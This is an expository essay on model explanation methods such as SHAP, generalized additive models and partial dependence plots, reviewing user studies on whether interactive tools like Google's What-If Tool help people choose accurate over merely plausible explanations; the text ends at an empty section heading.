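# Do interactive interpretability tools help users choose accurate explanations over plausible but wrong ones?

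## What model explanations and interactive tools are, and how an explanation can be plausible but wrong

A machine learning model is a program that has learned from past examples how to turn an input into an output. In medicine, lending and the courts, the input is often one row of a table. Each column is a feature (age, years of schooling, hours worked per week), and the output is a score, such as the probability that the person earns more than $50,000 a year. Two public datasets are common in research on explaining such models. The Adult Income dataset covers about 45,000 people from the 1994 United States census, with 14 features for each. The Titanic dataset lists the ship's passengers, and the model predicts who survived.

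People build explanations because the most accurate models are often so complex that even experts struggle to follow them. An explanation is a statement or display that gives the reason for a model's output or describes how the model behaves in general. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace the need for explanations to people's inability to fully specify what they want from a model. For example, a bank cannot list in advance every kind of unfairness its loan model should avoid, so someone has to examine how the model arrives at its scores and judge whether its method is sound. A convincing explanation that misdescribes the model may be worse than none, because that person will approve the model without having really checked it.

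An interpretability tool is software that produces explanations of a model. A static tool gives the user charts or text to read, while an interactive tool responds to the user, for instance by filtering the data, rerunning the model on an edited row or answering a question. The designers of interactive tools hoped that such probing would make people think harder about a model and understand it more accurately.

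### The main kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for one output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, one of the best-known methods. SHAP starts from a base value, the model's average output, which is the best guess for a passenger about whom nothing is known. It then reveals the passenger's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected prediction.

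Suppose, with invented figures, that a Titanic model uses only sex and class and has a base value of 0.38. Revealing that a passenger is a woman moves the expected score to 0.74, and revealing that she travelled first class moves it on to 0.95. Sex gets 0.36 of credit and class 0.21. Reveal class before sex, though, and the steps come out differently: up to 0.62, then up to 0.95, so that class gets 0.24 and sex 0.33. SHAP averages over the possible orders:

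0.38 (base) + 0.345 (sex) + 0.225 (class) = 0.95 (the model's output)

Lundberg and Lee call this exact match "local accuracy". Fourteen features can be ordered in about 87 billion ways, so software samples the orders or uses shortcuts suited to the type of model. LIME, an older method in the same family, calculates contributions by fitting a simple linear formula to the model's predictions for inputs similar to the row.

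A generalized additive model doesn't need a separate explainer such as SHAP or LIME, because users can read each feature's contribution to the score directly from the model. Each feature has a curve that shows how much each of its values adds to or subtracts from the score. To score a person, the software adds the contributions for that person's values to a baseline, then uses a fixed function to convert the total to a probability. If the baseline is −1.0 and the curves give +0.4 for age, +2.0 for capital gains and −0.6 for marital status (invented figures again), the total is 0.8, which converts to a probability of about 0.69.

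In *InterpretML*, Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released the Explainable Boosting Machine, a modern version of this design that can also add terms for pairs of features. They call such models "glassbox", in contrast to "blackbox" models, which need a separate explainer. On the Adult Income data, being readable did not much reduce the model's performance. It scored 0.928 on a measure of ranking where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, level with LightGBM, a widely used blackbox method.

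A partial dependence plot shows more broadly how the model's prediction tends to change with one feature. To plot the effect of age, we set every passenger's age to 20, leave the other features unchanged, and average the model's predictions. We then repeat this for 30, 40 and so on, and draw a line through the averages. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, a chapter of an online textbook, notes that the relationship in such a plot is causal for the model but not necessarily in the real world.

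The textbook chapter also warns of two problems. First, assigning people new values can create unrealistic rows, such as someone two metres tall who weighs under 50 kilograms, and the average then includes the model's predictions for those rows. Second, averaging can cancel out opposite effects. If a feature raises the prediction for half the rows and lowers it for the other half, the line can come out flat, and a reader will conclude that the feature does nothing.

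Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish global interpretability, knowing the patterns present in general, from local interpretability, knowing the reasons for one decision. The partial dependence plot is global and the SHAP sum for a single passenger is local, but averaging the size of the SHAP contributions over all passengers gives a global ranking of features. Many errors arise when a reader uses a global chart to explain a single decision.

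### What a user can do with the two tools

A survey of 100 user studies, *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), reports that explanations are still mostly static displays, although researchers are putting more effort into interactive ones. Google's What-If Tool and Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard are two of the most comprehensive interactive tools.

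Google launched the What-If Tool in September 2018. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, 2018) introduced it with questions practitioners might ask about a model, such as how changing a data point would affect the prediction and whether the model performs differently for different groups. Answering these questions used to require writing one-off code. In the tool, the user clicks on a row, types a new value and reruns the model. This is called a what-if probe.

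*The What-If Tool: Interactive Probing of Machine Learning Models* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates the features on a neural network that predicts income from the census data. For one person with capital gains of $3,411, the network gives a score of 0.336 for high income. Changing the gains to $20,000 raises the score to 0.991. So far the network looks sensible, because more investment income leads to a higher predicted income.

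They then ask the tool for the nearest counterfactual, the most similar person in the data for whom the model made the opposite prediction. The tool measures similarity by adding up the differences across all features, after scaling each numerical difference by how much the feature varies in the data. The match is slightly younger, works longer hours, and has capital gains of zero. The last difference is odd, but it proves little on its own because age and hours differ too. The partial dependence plot, however, shows that the network associates small, non-zero gains with low income, large gains with high income, and zero with neither. (About 90% of the people in the sample had no gains.) A user who only increased the number would have seen nothing to contradict the simpler explanation that higher gains make a high-income prediction more likely.

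The What-If Tool also lets the user split the data by one or two features, such as sex and race, and compare accuracy and error rates across the groups. If the user loads two models, it plots one model's scores against the other's, so the rows on which they disagree appear off the diagonal.

Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard offers a similar range of tools, arranged differently. Interpret-Community's *Visualizations* describes four tabs: model performance, data exploration, global feature importance, and a combined tab for individual importance and what-if analysis. The user can define a group, such as women under 30, and examine it in all four tabs, or compare the important features of up to three groups. Clicking on a feature's bar opens a plot of how that feature's values relate to its influence. Clicking on a person shows their local attributions and a curve of how their prediction would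 change as one feature increases from its minimum to its maximum. The user can also edit the person's values and save the hypothetical result.

Microsoft has since built a broader product, the Responsible AI dashboard. It can generate counterfactuals by looking for the smallest changes to a row that alter the prediction. In Microsoft's example, a loan applicant would have got the loan with $10,000 more in annual income and two fewer credit cards. The What-If Tool instead finds an existing row in the data.

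### A plausible answer that is false of the model

A claim about a model is accurate if it is true of the model, whether or not it is true of the world. The neural network's dip for small capital gains is an accurate finding in this sense, even if no such dip exists in reality. A claim is plausible if it convinces people, either because it fits common sense or because a chart seems to support it, and many claims are both accurate and plausible.

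*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a plausible explanation is wrong. A LightGBM model of the Titanic data predicts that a first-class passenger survived. The passenger is 37, paid a fare of $52.55 and has a family count of 3. The question is which single change would make the model predict death instead.

| Change | Why it might seem right | Does the prediction flip? |
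|---|---|---|
| Family from 3 to 5 | More relatives to shepherd to the rafts | Yes |
| Fare from $52.55 to $10 | Cheap tickets went with cabins on the lower decks | Yes |
| Age from 37 to 70 | Older passengers were less likely to survive | No |

Kaur and colleagues classify the fare as both plausible and accurate, the family size as accurate, and the age as plausible but inaccurate. The age explanation is inaccurate because adding 33 years while leaving the passenger in first class is not enough to change the outcome. A partial dependence plot for age could easily encourage the mistake, because its line averages over passengers of every class. A user who thought to type 70 into the age box of an interactive tool would see the mistake in seconds.

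The edit changes only the fare, and the class column still reads "first", so a change of class can't be what flips the prediction. Someone who thinks it is could still choose the right answer, but their reason would be wrong about the model.

Researchers who design counterfactuals often use "plausible" in another sense, to mean that the altered row describes a person who could really exist. A row with a $10 first-class ticket is unlikely to be plausible in that sense. In the Titanic example, "plausible" describes a claim about the model, and such a claim can be accurate even if the row is unrealistic.

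### Misread explanations and unfaithful ones

The age mistake is the reader's, but an explanation can also be wrong itself. Researchers call an explanation unfaithful when it misrepresents how the model reached its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They describe a system in which one component makes a decision and another, trained on explanations that people wrote, produces a fluent justification for it. The justification may persuade people, but nothing guarantees that it reflects how the system made the decision. In their worst case, a judge reads such an explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and takes it for the model's real grounds.

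They think faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must differ from the model on some inputs, and anyone looking for a counterexample will nearly always find one. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or region of the inputs.

This leaves two ways for a user to end up with a false belief. In one, the explanation is faithful but the user misreads it. The curves of a generalized additive model are as faithful as an explanation can be, since the model consists of them, but people can still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Users can also misread attributions. In the invented sum above, class contributed 0.225 to the woman's score of 0.95. That figure compares her with an average over the passengers in the data, but a user might subtract it and wrongly infer that she would have scored 0.725 in third class. Finding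 that score requires running the model with her class changed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the confusion of attributions with the effects of changing a feature "a major source of misinterpretation".

In the other case, the user reads the explanation correctly but the explanation itself is wrong, which is not rare. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that both explanations ranked the features in the same order, and 0 that the rankings were unrelated. They also cite work showing that an adversary can produce almost any attribution map while barely changing the prediction.

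In their view, every attribution method relies on assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be "absent". Asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct therefore usually means asking which assumptions one prefers. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure faithfulness either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a November 2026 thesis, notes that the available tests are proxies based on different assumptions, and that their results can vary across tasks and models.

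If Sarpong and Commey are right, "which feature mattered most?" may have no single true answer for a complex model. With a what-if probe, users can ask a question that does have one, such as "would the prediction flip at age 70?", and anyone with access to the model can find the answer. This makes probes attractive for guarding against both kinds of error, because the new score comes directly from the model, not from an explanation method. However, each probe gives an answer for only one row of data.

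### How researchers score understanding

The most common objective test is forward simulation, in which people see an input, usually with an explanation, and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. With two possible outputs, random answering scores 50% on average (the chance level). Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe counterfactual simulation, in which people say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. The Titanic question is an example. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), the experimenter instead changes the input and the participant predicts the model's new output.

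In forward simulation, participants who ignore the explanation and answer from common sense will often predict the model correctly, because models are mostly right about the world. The test therefore separates accurate explanations from merely plausible ones only on items where common sense and the model disagree, as they do over the 70-year-old in first class. One solution is to use a task where common sense doesn't help. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify artificial line charts, about which nobody has intuitions.

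Another way is to write questions with a known answer and include tempting wrong answers among the options. Kaur and colleagues did this for their 2024 experiment with practitioners. One question showed the attributions for a person whose income the model had predicted to be above $50,000, and asked what the model had predicted and why. One wrong option was that the income was low because the baseline had a large negative influence, which someone might conclude from a glance at the chart. Another was that it was low because the person had never married, which fits a stereotype. The wrong answer a participant chooses gives some indication of what misled them.

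Researchers can also show people explanations of two models, one of which the researchers know relies on a bad cue, and ask which model will do better on new cases. This is close to what practitioners do at work, but it is a coarse measure, because a single clue can reveal the answer and a guesser is right half the time. Planting errors in the data comes even closer to real work. Kaur and colleagues replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners in the census data with 38, the average, to see whether participants would notice. A participant who finds such an error has learned something true about the data. A miss is harder to interpret, because the participant may never have looked.

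Asking people whether they understand, or which of two explanations they find better, is much easier, and many studies do it. Jacovi and Goldberg object that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model just by looking at it, because anyone who knew enough about the model to judge would not need the explanation. Ratings measure how convincing an explanation is, so a plausible but false one scores well by definition. Jacovi and Goldberg are nearly as wary of measuring how well people perform a task with an explanation's help. For example, a tool could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the model and make better decisions, even though the highlights would be false explanations of its predictions.

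The experiment by Baer and colleagues supports the worry about ratings. They varied how much of each highlighted region matched the part of the chart that determined the AI's answer, from 100% down to 55%. Participants' ratings of their own experience tracked how well they could predict the AI's answers only when the explanations were fully correct. Prediction scores were also an imperfect measure of understanding, because some participants predicted the AI's answers accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used.

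## The view that interaction makes users deliberate and choose accurately

A what-if probe would expose the mistake about the Titanic passenger's age, but someone who already feels sure of the answer has little reason to run one. Anyone arguing for interactive tools therefore has to explain why people settle for plausible answers and why interaction would stop them.

### Why people settle for a plausible answer

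The organisational theorist Karl Weick studied how people make sense of surprising events, and argued that they put plausibility before accuracy. They want a story that fits the facts they have noticed and lets them get on with what they were doing. He gave practical reasons for this. People have too much information to take in, so they filter it in a way that helps them act but does not help them deliberate. They also cannot tell whether their reading of events is correct until they have acted on it.

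In *Sensible AI* (2022), Kaur, Adar and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning. They claim that people who have plausible explanations of a prediction are not inclined to search for the accurate one among them. They imagine a radiologist using a model that looks for COVID-19 in chest X-rays and highlights the areas that influenced its prediction. Some of these areas are in the lungs. Others are near the edges of the image and reflect differences in how the X-rays were taken that happened to correlate with the disease. The radiologist might see the highlighted areas in the lungs and stop there, or might notice the edges and conclude that the patient was coughing and couldn't keep still. The second case is more worrying because the radiologist has seen evidence against the model and explained it away.

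Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality is more specific about when people stop looking. People have limited time, information and mental capacity, so they "satisfice" (a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice"), taking an option that meets their own standard of good enough rather than comparing every option to find the best. Kaur and colleagues, who built their 2024 practitioner experiment on this theory, give the example of a diner who orders a popular dish from a delivery app without considering the whole menu. Satisficing is usually a sensible way to choose dinner, but it leads to the wrong answer on the Titanic question if age comes to mind before fare, because "older passengers were less likely to survive" sounds good enough that people stop looking.

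Psychologists also distinguish two kinds of thinking, which Daniel Kahneman popularized as System 1 and System 2. System 1 is quick and relies on rules of thumb, while System 2 is slow, deliberate and tiring. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that most designers of AI explanations have tacitly assumed that users will apply System 2 to each one. In practice, users seem to form a general impression of how competent the AI is, and the mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression. Buçinca and colleagues don't think quick judgement is always bad, since much of an expert's skill consists of it.

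These theories suggest somewhat different remedies. If people stop because looking further takes too much effort, a tool that makes checking easier should keep them going. If they are thinking too quickly, something has to interrupt them. If they want a good story, extra information may only give them more material for it. Interactive tools most obviously reduce the effort of checking, but their supporters hope they will do more.

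### Explanations that users can question

In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) argue that a complete trace of a large neural network's calculation would be accurate but far too complex to follow, while any simplification leaves something out. Users need a way to tell whether the missing part matters, so Weld and Bansal propose letting them "drill down until they are satisfied with their understanding".

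They list the follow-up questions that a good system would support. A user might ask why the model did not give some other answer, or ask for more detail about one group, such as women over 50. The user might also want to see the training examples that most influenced a decision, or to edit the input and rerun the model.

They illustrate this with an imagined conversation about a model that tells dogs from fish. The model correctly labels a picture as a fish, but the explanation makes the user worry that the model is relying on the background. The user asks for the influential training images. These contain sea anemones but also suggest that the model is recognising clownfish. To be more confident, the user removes the background from the picture and runs the model again.

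Weld and Bansal also propose a definition of intelligibility that suits interactive tools. They consider a model intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how changing a feature will change the output. They think this is a better criterion than forward simulation, in which people predict the output itself. If they are right, what-if probes give users direct practice at understanding a model.

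Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, want users to control the content of an explanation as well as its display. They argue that a partial dependence plot that responds to the mouse has an interactive interface but a fixed explanation. Their system, Glass-Box, answers spoken or typed questions about a model's loan decisions. A user who asks "Why?" gets the smallest set of changes that would have altered the decision. The user can then ask for a reason that includes or excludes a particular feature, or ask a "What if?" question.

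This directly addresses satisficing. In the Titanic case, a user who had been content with age as the explanation could ask for one that did not involve age, and would get a rival answer without thinking of it themselves. Sokol and Flach also point out that people differ in what they know and what they want to find out, so letting them steer saves the designer from guessing.

### The argument in five premises

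Put together, the case for interactive tools seems to need five premises:

1. Users will use the interactive features.
2. Using them will make users spend more time and engage more with the model.
3. This engagement will be deliberate.
4. Deliberation will favour accurate answers over merely plausible ones.
5. The tool holds the information that tells the accurate answers from the plausible ones.

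People have questions that a single chart doesn't answer, and a tool that answers them in seconds gives them a reason to ask. Sokol and Flach showed Glass-Box to 17 people at a scientific conference and a public festival, and most enjoyed questioning it. Many said the personalised answers told them what they wanted to know, unlike the default explanation. But Sokol and Flach approached only people who had already shown an interest, and collected opinions without testing anyone's understanding.

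The main reason to doubt that people will use the interactive features is that asking questions takes effort. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an analysis of more than 100 studies by Louise David and colleagues, which found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a large range of tasks. Weld and Bansal describe users drilling down until they are satisfied, but users who settle for a good-enough explanation are satisfied early. The user in their fish example keeps asking questions because of a suspicion held from the start.

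The premise that interaction increases time and engagement may not always hold. Each probe takes a few seconds, and users may follow a surprising result with another probe. But a probe can also replace slower work, such as writing code, so the user finishes sooner. Time on the tool also includes time spent searching through menus, which isn't engagement with the model.

There is reason to expect users to engage deliberately. They can take in a static chart at a glance, but to run a probe they have to choose a row, a feature and a new value, which requires at least a partial hypothesis. If the result contradicts that hypothesis, they have something to explain, and Weick thought that people's efforts to make sense of things are most prominent when their expectations break down.

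But users can also probe for confirmation. In the census example, someone who only ever increases the capital gains can come away more convinced of something false. Current tools also show users everything and leave them to decide where to look. In *Sensible AI*, Kaur and colleagues, following Weick, warn that this free exploration produces several competing readings of the model, and that people may choose among them thoughtfully or arbitrarily.

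The premise that deliberation favours accuracy has the most experimental support, which comes from studies that forced people to think. But people can also think carefully to defend a first impression, as the radiologist did when coming up with the coughing patient.

A what-if probe can provide the information needed to settle the Titanic question, but users have to think of the right probe and interpret the result. Sokol and Flach point out that a system offering several kinds of explanation may give contradictory ones, a problem that Weld and Bansal leave open. Glass-Box is less prone to this because its explanations come directly from the structure of a simple model, a decision tree. If its explanations still contradict one another, that indicates flaws in the model itself. Glass-Box users also tended to apply an explanation of one loan applicant to similar applicants, for whom it might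 not hold. They could have checked by asking "What if?" about one of those applicants.

### Evidence from forcing people to think

A cognitive forcing function is a measure that interrupts quick judgement at the moment of decision. Examples from medicine include checklists, diagnostic time-outs and asking a doctor to explicitly rule out an alternative. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which such measures improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases did. Asking people to consider whether a headline is accurate also seems to reduce the misinformation they spread, according to *When are cognitive forcing functions interesting*, a 2022 post on a statistics blog.

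Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea on AI advice with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. On a quarter of the questions, it had missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrate.

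In the two ordinary designs, participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one design added a note when the AI was uncertain. Of the three forcing designs, one showed the suggestion only if the participant clicked a button, one showed it after the participant made an initial decision, and one showed it after a 30-second wait. Other participants worked without AI. The table gives the share of answers that identified the right ingredient to remove. Guessing would score about 10%.

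| Questions | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Those the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers and cut how often participants followed its mistake from 64% to 48%. Overall scores hardly changed, however. Since the AI erred on a quarter of the questions, these figures imply that participants using the forcing designs did slightly worse when it was right, scoring roughly 67% against 72%. On the questions the AI got wrong, participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. They also rated the forcing designs as more complex.

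The researchers report that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, that half of the sample went from 2% to 11% correct on the full decision, including the replacement. The other half went from 3% to 6%, which was not a statistically significant gain. But the two halves improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient (from 8% to 29%, and from 9% to 26%), so it is less clear that forcing helped one half more than the other.

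This is decent evidence that making people think can lead to better answers, but weaker evidence that thinking harder helps them understand a model. Participants could find the starchy ingredient by looking at the plate, without understanding the AI, whereas a practitioner who wants to know why a model gave a certain score has no such independent way to check. On the questions the AI got wrong, participants who never saw the AI did best. So forcing may have worked by protecting people's own judgement from a bad suggestion, without making them examine the explanation more closely.

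Forcing someone to think is also very different from offering them tools to explore. A forcing function removes or delays the quick option, whereas an interactive dashboard keeps it, for example as a bar chart of the most important features, and adds slower options. Someone who finds a good-enough answer in the chart can ignore the rest. The design with the button comes closest to a dashboard because participants chose whether to click, but those who didn't click had to work out the answer themselves.

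*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) also tests withholding information. In its two studies, 264 and 210 participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected mistakes in short texts. Showing them only part of the explanation for a suggested solution reduced their overreliance on incorrect suggestions.

Some of the design ideas in *Sensible AI* are closer to forcing users to think than to letting them explore freely. Kaur and colleagues argue that people understand a model less well if they see an explanation before they have had a chance to reflect. They suggest that a tool could sometimes prompt users to judge whether a feature's importance makes sense, or show the least important features instead of the most important. It could also prompt a doctor to look at cases with similar inputs and different diagnoses.

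### From the argument to ten predictions

To test whether interactive tools make users deliberate and choose accurately, Kaur and colleagues first plotted ways of working by time and mental effort, two common measures of bounded rationality. Maximising, the ideal of weighing every option, takes a lot of both, while satisficing takes little of either. They expected static tools to produce satisficing because ready-made charts spare practitioners the work of finding a suitable method, writing the code and getting it to work before they see any explanation.

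Interactive tools were supposed to produce "optimising", in which people spend more time but less effort. The remaining cell of the grid combines little time with great effort. Kaur and colleagues associated this combination with urgent decisions in fields such as healthcare and aviation, and did not plan to test it.

The researchers registered ten predictions, two for each of five measures, before collecting data. Effort was measured by participants' own ratings on a standard workload questionnaire, and hints were optional tips that came with the questions.

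| Measure | Static tools | Interactive tools |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Less | More |
| Effort | Less | Less |
| Hints used | Fewer | Fewer |
| Accuracy of answers | Lower | Higher |
| Type of answer | Plausible | Accurate |

Three earlier publications were cited to support the claim that interaction promotes deliberation. Two are about people who teach or correct a model as it learns, and the third is a study of how data scientists explored a prototype tool called Gamut. Teaching a model is a different task from inspecting a finished one, so the predictions about interactive tools rested more on theory than on similar experiments.

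Kaur and colleagues expected interactive tools to make people deliberate while reporting less effort. These predictions seem at odds, because deliberate thinking takes effort. Both could hold if a tool saves more effort on coding than it adds in thinking, but an overall workload score doesn't measure the two separately.

The wording of the predictions leaves open what "more" and "higher" are relative to, but the stated plan was to compare people who had tools with people who had none. That makes the prediction about time hard to confirm, because dashboard users would have to take longer than people writing their own code. The comparison with static tools is more informative about whether interaction itself helps.

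The last prediction in the table, which bears most directly on the designers' hope, is that when people use interpretability tools "with their full range of interactive features", they will select "accurate (rather than plausible or inaccurate)" responses to questions about the data and model.

Taken literally, the prediction about answer types is stricter than what the designers hope for. Kaur and colleagues put an answer in the plausible category even if it is also true. In the Titanic example, the changes in family size and fare both flip the outcome, but only choosing family size would support the prediction. A user who chose the fare would count against it, despite being correct on the accuracy measure. The designers' hope would be met if people chose either true answer over the age, but the practitioners who used interactive tools were no more accurate than those who used static ones.

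## The view that interaction adds effort, and the view that only easier checking helps

Kaur and colleagues concluded from practitioners' results in their study that interactivity can do more harm than good, because current tools take more effort to use than their benefits justify. Research on AI advice suggests instead that people catch mistakes when checking is easy. If that is right, it matters much less whether a tool is interactive.

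### When the tool is too much work

Kaur and colleagues argue that adding interactive features brings diminishing returns. Each extra chart, filter or toggle gives users a little more information, but users have to find it, learn to read it and connect it with everything else on the screen. One practitioner who used Google's What-If Tool complained of "a ton of colors + words + toggles". Others struggled to relate the displays to one another.

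Overloaded users still have to give an answer, and according to Kaur and colleagues, they fall back on rules of thumb or use a few features only to confirm what they already assumed. The researchers call this state "surviving" and place it in the low-time, high-effort cell of their grid, which they had not planned to test.

Satisficing users also settle early on a plausible answer, but for nearly the opposite reason. They glance at a chart, find it easy to understand and see no need to go on, whereas users who are merely surviving find the tool hard and want to be done with it. A design that slows people down might help the first group but would probably make things worse for the second. Kaur and colleagues want tools that require a moderate amount of effort. They suggest helping people form a question before showing them outputs, and combining interactive features with writing code.

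Kaur and colleagues proposed this account after seeing their results, and they don't keep its two terms apart. In their conclusion, they write that interactivity burdens people so much that they satisfice, apparently out of frustration. The effort scores fit this account, but the researchers concede that the study's design could have raised those scores. The two states are also hard to tell apart from what users report. One What-If Tool user reported relying mostly on common sense, such as the idea that income rises with age and working hours. The user was clearly applying a rule of thumb, but may have been worn out by the tool or may never have felt a need for it.

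### Feeling that one understands

People may also stop because they think they already understand. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil found that people overrate their understanding of things like tides and rainbows, and lower their ratings after having to explain them. One proposed cause of this "illusion of explanatory depth" is that people who can name the parts of a system feel they know how it works. Feature attributions could easily have this effect, because they show which features moved a score and by how much, but not how the features interact.

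Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people who mostly had no practical knowledge of AI. They built a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk of default. Following SHAP, the spreadsheet shaded a cell red if the cell's feature had raised the estimate and blue if it had lowered it. Users could sort the rows, load another 16 requests, or, as a what-if probe, invent a request and see the model's prediction.

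Forty people explored the spreadsheet with a moderator present, and 107 did so alone online. Both groups then explained in writing how the model worked and answered eight test questions. For six questions, they chose the model's estimate from five ranges, and for the other two, they chose which of three requests had the highest or lowest estimate. Participants also rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 during the study.

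| When they rated their understanding | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, people answered 2.85 questions correctly with a moderator and 2.66 online, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Although most of their answers were wrong, their confidence ratings fell only when they saw their results. The online group ended up less confident than it had been before seeing any explanations.

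This suggests that it matters whether people predict the result of a what-if probe before running it. Those who predict it find out at once if they were wrong, while those who just watch the number change can fit almost any result into what they already believe.

The study doesn't show that interaction causes the illusion, because nobody used a static version of the spreadsheet. Chromik and colleagues also didn't test anyone before showing the explanations, so we can't compare the rise in how well participants felt they understood with any change in how well they actually did. Some of the final drop may reflect disappointment with a hard test. Participants' predictions were only about one range off on average.

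### What it costs to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, agree that people avoid effort, but argue that people will make an effort when it is worthwhile. They studied overreliance, which means accepting an AI's suggestion when it is wrong. A person can accept a suggestion, ignore it and do the task alone, or check it using an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh the effort of each option against its benefits, often unconsciously.

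In this view, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking the AI's answer much easier. Many earlier experiments found no reduction, and the researchers think this is because checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, reading an AI's explanation of its answer to a comprehension question can take as much effort as reading the passage.

They tested the idea with mazes, in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to work out which of four exits they could reach from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw an explanation, a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

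| Change | Size of maze | Acceptance of wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a highlighted path | 10×10 or 25×25 | No clear difference |
| Adding a highlighted path | 50×50 | Lower |
| Writing the path out in words instead of highlighting it | 25×25 or 50×50 | Higher |
| Paying 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent | 50×50 | Lower |

These effects are estimates from a statistical model. For the highlighted path in the largest maze, the estimate is 1.74, with a 95% credible interval of 0.89 to 2.76. If the scale is log-odds, which seems likely, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were nearly six times as high without the path.

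The result for written paths is the most relevant to interpretability tools. The written directions (such as "left, up, right") gave the same kind of information as the highlighting, but people had to trace the steps themselves. They accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who had no explanation. A dashboard could likewise contain everything a user needs and still not help them reject wrong explanations.

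In a small exploratory study, the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong suggestion, but each of them saw only about three, and the colour made the mistake very easy to spot.

The last study measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or a smaller sum for solving it with the path as well. The researchers adjusted the smaller sum after each choice to find the amount at which participants valued the two options equally. People gave up about 17 more credits for a path in the 25×25 maze than in the 10×10 one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

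This is good evidence that people respond to how much effort checking takes, at least in mazes. But a defender of the theory could explain away any failure by saying that the explanation didn't make checking easy enough. Vasconcelos and colleagues had begun with two studies that used questions about Wikipedia passages, and stopped them early when no large effect appeared. They decided afterwards that the hard version was too easy, because people could skim the text for the answer. Many participants did report skimming, but the researchers had not foreseen the problem. The last maze study is useful partly because it measures how much people value an explanation separately from how often they make mistakes.

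### Explanations as certificates

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, go further. They argue that explanations improve decisions made with AI advice only to the extent that they let people verify the advice. (This is the same Weld who had proposed in 2018 that users drill down until they are satisfied.)

They compare the maze to computer science problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match can take a very long search, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once. Computer scientists call such a solution a certificate, and the highlighted path serves as one for the maze.

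Fok and Weld then reviewed 29 results from earlier studies to see whether people working with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. They judged that the explanation did not allow verification in 24 cases. In 21 of these, the explanation brought no such gain, and in the other three, the AI's suggestions and confidence scores did just as well without it. In the remaining five cases, the explanation did allow verification, and people working with the AI did better than either alone. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public, which is a reason for some caution about this pattern.

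Two of the five successes used interactive explanations, while the maze highlights were static. Liu, Lai and Tan also tested interactive explanations in their study of reoffending predictions, which is among the failures. This supports the idea that interactivity doesn't determine whether explanations help. Fok and Weld think explanations on demand might make verification easier, but they warn that these often take more time and effort to use and can reinforce people's biases.

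Feature attributions do badly by this standard because they describe how an AI reached its answer, which rarely establishes whether the answer is right. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. That looks like a good reason, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. Fok and Weld call this problem "plausible but wrong". Users also sometimes reject a right answer because the AI reached it for a bad reason.

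Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions and explicitly exclude debugging and auditing, where explanations may be more useful. They consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision because a bank, for example, can't find out whether an applicant will repay a loan by studying its model, however faithful the explanation. Applying their argument to interpretability tools means treating faithfulness as essential, because the question is then how the model behaves. Rerunning the model can provide the evidence needed to check an explanation.

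### One edit against twenty charts

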